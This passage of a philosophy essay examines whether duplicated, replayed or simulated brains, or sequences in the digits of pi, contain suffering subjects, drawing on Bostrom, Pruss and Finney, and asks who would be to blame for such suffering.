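Duplication seems the better view. It implies that a second brain, or a second run of the program, adds an experience, but not that a replay does, since a replay may not be a run at all. A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks whether two identical experiences must be worth twice as much as one. Perhaps they needn't be if they are pleasant. This is harder to believe about pain, because the second John Smith gets no relief from the first having felt the same.

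### Counting minds

Bostrom then asks how one mind could become two. He imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious program. Somebody slides a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and component, then pulls the halves apart, leaving two computers that run the same program. He says the mind doubles when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond to inputs independently of the other.

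Yet no current was crossing the middle, so the insulation blocks nothing. It doubles the pain only by changing what *would* happen, just as the untouched piece of metal was supposed to end Olympia's toothache. Anyone who thinks experience depends only on actual events should be as suspicious of the doubling as of the toothache ending.

Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalists can't correctly count even two separate copies of a mind. Two of Kanai and Ma's two-bit machines, both running through 01, 10, 01, 10, can also be treated as one machine. The two x registers become a single part, which is at 0 when both hold 0, at 1 when both hold 1, and broken when they differ, and the two y registers are combined in the same way. The pair then follows the same rule as each machine. If the machine were complicated enough to be a mind, the pair would have the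 same organisation and would also be a mind, so copying one mind would result in three.

A functionalist could object that the pair isn't one system, since both machines keep working when the pair is supposedly broken. Pruss answers by adding a man called Black, who watches both machines and will blow them up if they ever differ. They never do, so he does nothing, but the pair now has a real way to break. It would be very strange if his watching created another mind.

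It seems more natural to say that the pair's pain is the two machines' pain, counted again. Pruss anticipates this objection and argues that one mind can contain another. A tiny conscious person could do the job of a small part of your brain, and you would both have minds. But that person would have their own thoughts, whereas the pair would only repeat the thoughts of its parts. A functionalist can therefore refuse to count the same process twice without denying that the tiny person exists. This requires a rule for counting minds as well as a rule for what has one. Pruss is right that standard functionalism lacks the first rule, but adding it seems less drastic than abandoning functionalism.

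In another version, Pruss imagines doubling every chip and wire in an electronic mind, then cutting the connections between the two sets one at a time. He asks how many cuts it takes to make a second mind, and finds every answer arbitrary. He also rules out a half-mind partway through the cutting, because the second mind would either think the same sophisticated thoughts about general relativity as the first or not think at all.

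Bostrom's answer for a very similar case is that a second experience appears when a separated stretch of circuitry is large enough, and stays separate for long enough, to have produced that experience by itself. Partway through the cutting, there may be a second copy of *part* of the experience, rather than a faint copy of the whole. "Large enough" is vague, but so is every theory on which a brain has experiences and a single neuron doesn't.

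### Whether a subject can exist to a degree

Bostrom thinks a whole experience can exist to a degree. Suppose each new bit in the two-bit machine has a 99% chance of following the rule. Starting from 01, the machine will get through three updates without an error about 94% of the time. If coin tosses set the bits instead, the right states will still appear in 1 run out of 64.

Bostrom imagines a conscious program on a series of computers whose parts range from reliable to completely random, and considers only the runs in which every part happens to give the right result. The computer at the reliable end is running the program, while the one at the random end only matches it by chance. He finds it implausible that the experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability, and concludes that its quantity falls gradually, so that a computer might contain 0.85 of a mind. If the experience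 were pain, there would be less of it in the same sense as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do, but it wouldn't feel any milder.

This conclusion doesn't follow from gradual change in the machine, because it might be indeterminate whether an unreliable computer is running the program. Bostrom considers that possibility and suggests that fractions would make a vague concept more precise, but he gives no formula for calculating them. Still, the digits of pi belong at the random end of his series, where the quantity is zero, because no group of digits depends on the brain state that the previous group describes.

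Another reason to give a simulation less moral weight comes up in the discussion of *Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent*, which includes an example of mixing a simulated person with data about rocks. The post's author concluded that nobody can find out how torture would turn out without generating information that approximates it, but that diluting this information reduces its moral weight. This is plausible if dilution means using a cruder model of the person, because a crude enough model is no longer a person. But if it only means adding more rocks, the mixture still contains the person, and it would be absurd if storing more rock data made torturing them less serious.

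An essay on the website Reducing Suffering proposes a more general formula. It takes every way of reading a physical system as a computation, multiplies the moral value of that computation by a weight, and adds up the results:

value of the system = V₁w₁ + V₂w₂ + V₃w₃ + …

The weights add up to 1. A reading gets more weight if it is simple, if the system follows it reliably, and if the system would also have followed it in other circumstances. Suppose a reading as arithmetic has a value of 0 and a weight of 0.999, and a reading as torture has a value of −1,000 and a weight of 0.001. The system's value is then −1.

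The essay points out a problem with its own formula. Almost every physical process can very simply be read as a trivial computation, such as a single change from one state to another, so trivial computations get most of the weight. Unless their value is close to zero, together they could matter more than all human lives. The essay treats these weights as moral choices because, in its view, there is no deeper fact about which systems are conscious.

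Weighting minds by simplicity also has strange results for recordings. Finney (2008), in *Re: MGA 1*, applies the weighting he and Wei Dai developed, in which each extra bit of program length halves an experience's weight. He considers a woman whose brain develops a serious fault while cosmic rays happen to keep her neurons firing correctly. If a program needs at least a hundred extra bits to extract her experience from the damaged brain, the experience's weight falls by a factor of at least 2¹⁰⁰, and she is in effect a zombie. But Finney also notes that a recording might have far more weight than the brain it came from, because it lasts longer and is therefore easier to locate in time.

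We can estimate how much more for a recording of John Smith's torture, under four assumptions:

- The shortest program runs the laws of physics, then gives a place and a time at which to start reading.
- For his living brain, the starting time has to be correct to the millisecond.
- For a recording that sits on a disk for thirty years, any moment in those years will do.
- The two programs are otherwise equally long.

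Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10¹¹ milliseconds, which is close to 2⁴⁰, so the program for the recording can be about 40 bits shorter. That gives the recording about a trillion times the weight. If badness is proportional to weight, leaving the file on a shelf is about a trillion times worse than the torture.

One could avoid this by denying that a file on a shelf has any experience, but then simplicity no longer decides the case. Or one could use the weights only to predict what one will experience, which was their original purpose. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* uses them this way, and they help with Bostrom's insulated computer. Splitting a computer two atoms thick doubles the number of copies but can make each one harder to specify, so the total weight stays the same when the insulation is inserted.

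The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. Until someone answers it, there is little basis for thinking that a person in pain counts for less because the computer they run on is unreliable or hard to find.

### What John Smith should expect

The five scenarios look different if you are John Smith and somebody tells you this evening which one is planned for tonight. In scenario A, you should expect pain. You won't remember it tomorrow, but you will still feel it. People who say they would pay nothing to prevent A may be picturing the next morning instead of the night.

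In scenario B, you stay in bed while a simulation wakes up with your memories. *Weighting the probability of being a mind* describes the obvious way to calculate the chance that you are the simulation. If three computers simulate identical minds, and two show their minds a red light while the third shows a green one, the chance of seeing red is 2/3. By the same reasoning, if John Smith sleeps at home while nine simulations of him suffer, he should be 90% confident of waking up in pain.

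With nine replays of an old recording in place of the nine simulations, the answer is still 90% if each replay contains a subject, and zero if none does. The test adds to the moral question because deciding to care less about a strange machine has no effect on whether you will feel anything.

The test can't settle which answer is right, because you have to decide whether replays contain subjects before you can count the subjects. Even with computers that do contain subjects, the counting can go wrong. If one computer shows red and another green, the chance of red is 1/2. Sliding Bostrom's insulation into the red computer raises that chance to 2/3, although neither light has changed. And if Zuboff is right that one person has all of these experiences, you should expect both to sleep soundly and to suffer, so the 90% is meaningless.

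Another essay on Reducing Suffering asks whether you could tell from your own experience which of two differently built minds you were. This question is useful for comparing neurons with silicon chips, since a simulated John Smith presumably couldn't tell which he was made of. It doesn't help with a replay, because there the question is whether it has any experiences at all.

Putting a price on each scenario doesn't solve this either, because different beliefs can lead to the same prices. Suppose you would pay £1,000 to prevent A and £500 to prevent B. You might pay half as much to prevent B because you think there is a 50% chance that simulations feel anything, that you have a 50% chance of being the simulation, or that simulated pain matters half as much.

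In the pi case, nobody has scanned you, so the only connection between you and the digits is resemblance. If that were enough to make you expect the pain they describe, you should also expect the bliss described elsewhere in pi, and it would be unclear why either expectation should depend on anyone computing the digits.

### Who would be to blame

Intention doesn't settle whether a program contains a subject, but it matters a great deal when we judge the person who runs the program.

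The first person computes pi and has no reason to expect the output to describe a brain, let alone one in pain. Most of the evidence is against it, but if the right sequence were enough to create a conscious subject and her computer printed it, there would be a victim. She would be no more to blame for the victim's pain than someone whose footsteps set off an avalanche that no expert could have predicted.

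The second searches pi for a painful sequence. If she already has a recording of John Smith's torture and only wants to know where it occurs, finding it gives her its position and a second copy of the recording. If she has no recording, she needs a way to recognise a brain in pain. The obvious method is to work out what state would follow each described state and compare it with the next group of digits, but working that out simulates the brain for one step. If single steps can contain some experience, she may create a victim while checking the digits, even though the digits contain no experience.

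Her motive matters too. Suppose she prints the sequence because she believes it will make someone suffer. If she is wrong, she has hurt nobody, but she is like a man who stabs a pile of pillows in the dark because he thinks his enemy is asleep there. *Reality+* mentions a version of virtue ethics that judges acts by the kind of person who would do them, and by that standard what she did was cruel. If she thought the digits were inert and was only curious, she has done much less wrong. Her motive doesn't affect whether the digits contain a subject, so her cruelty wouldn't show that there was a victim.

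The third person loads the first state from the sequence into a brain simulator and runs it, with the torturer's signals as input. If computational functionalism is true, somebody now suffers, and it makes no difference to them that their first state came from pi instead of a scan. She can't excuse herself by saying that the digits were already there, because she chose to run a simulation from the state they contained.

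Someone who runs a simulation of a mind in pain may doubt that a computer can feel anything. But if she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it can, she has accepted a one in ten chance of torturing someone. Unless subjects can exist in fractions, there is either a whole victim or none, not a tenth of the pain, and she is to blame for taking the risk in both cases. Someone who builds a program to predict people's behaviour, and never suspects that its models might be conscious, could cause just as much suffering and deserve far less blame. How much less depends on whether they had good reason to suspect it.
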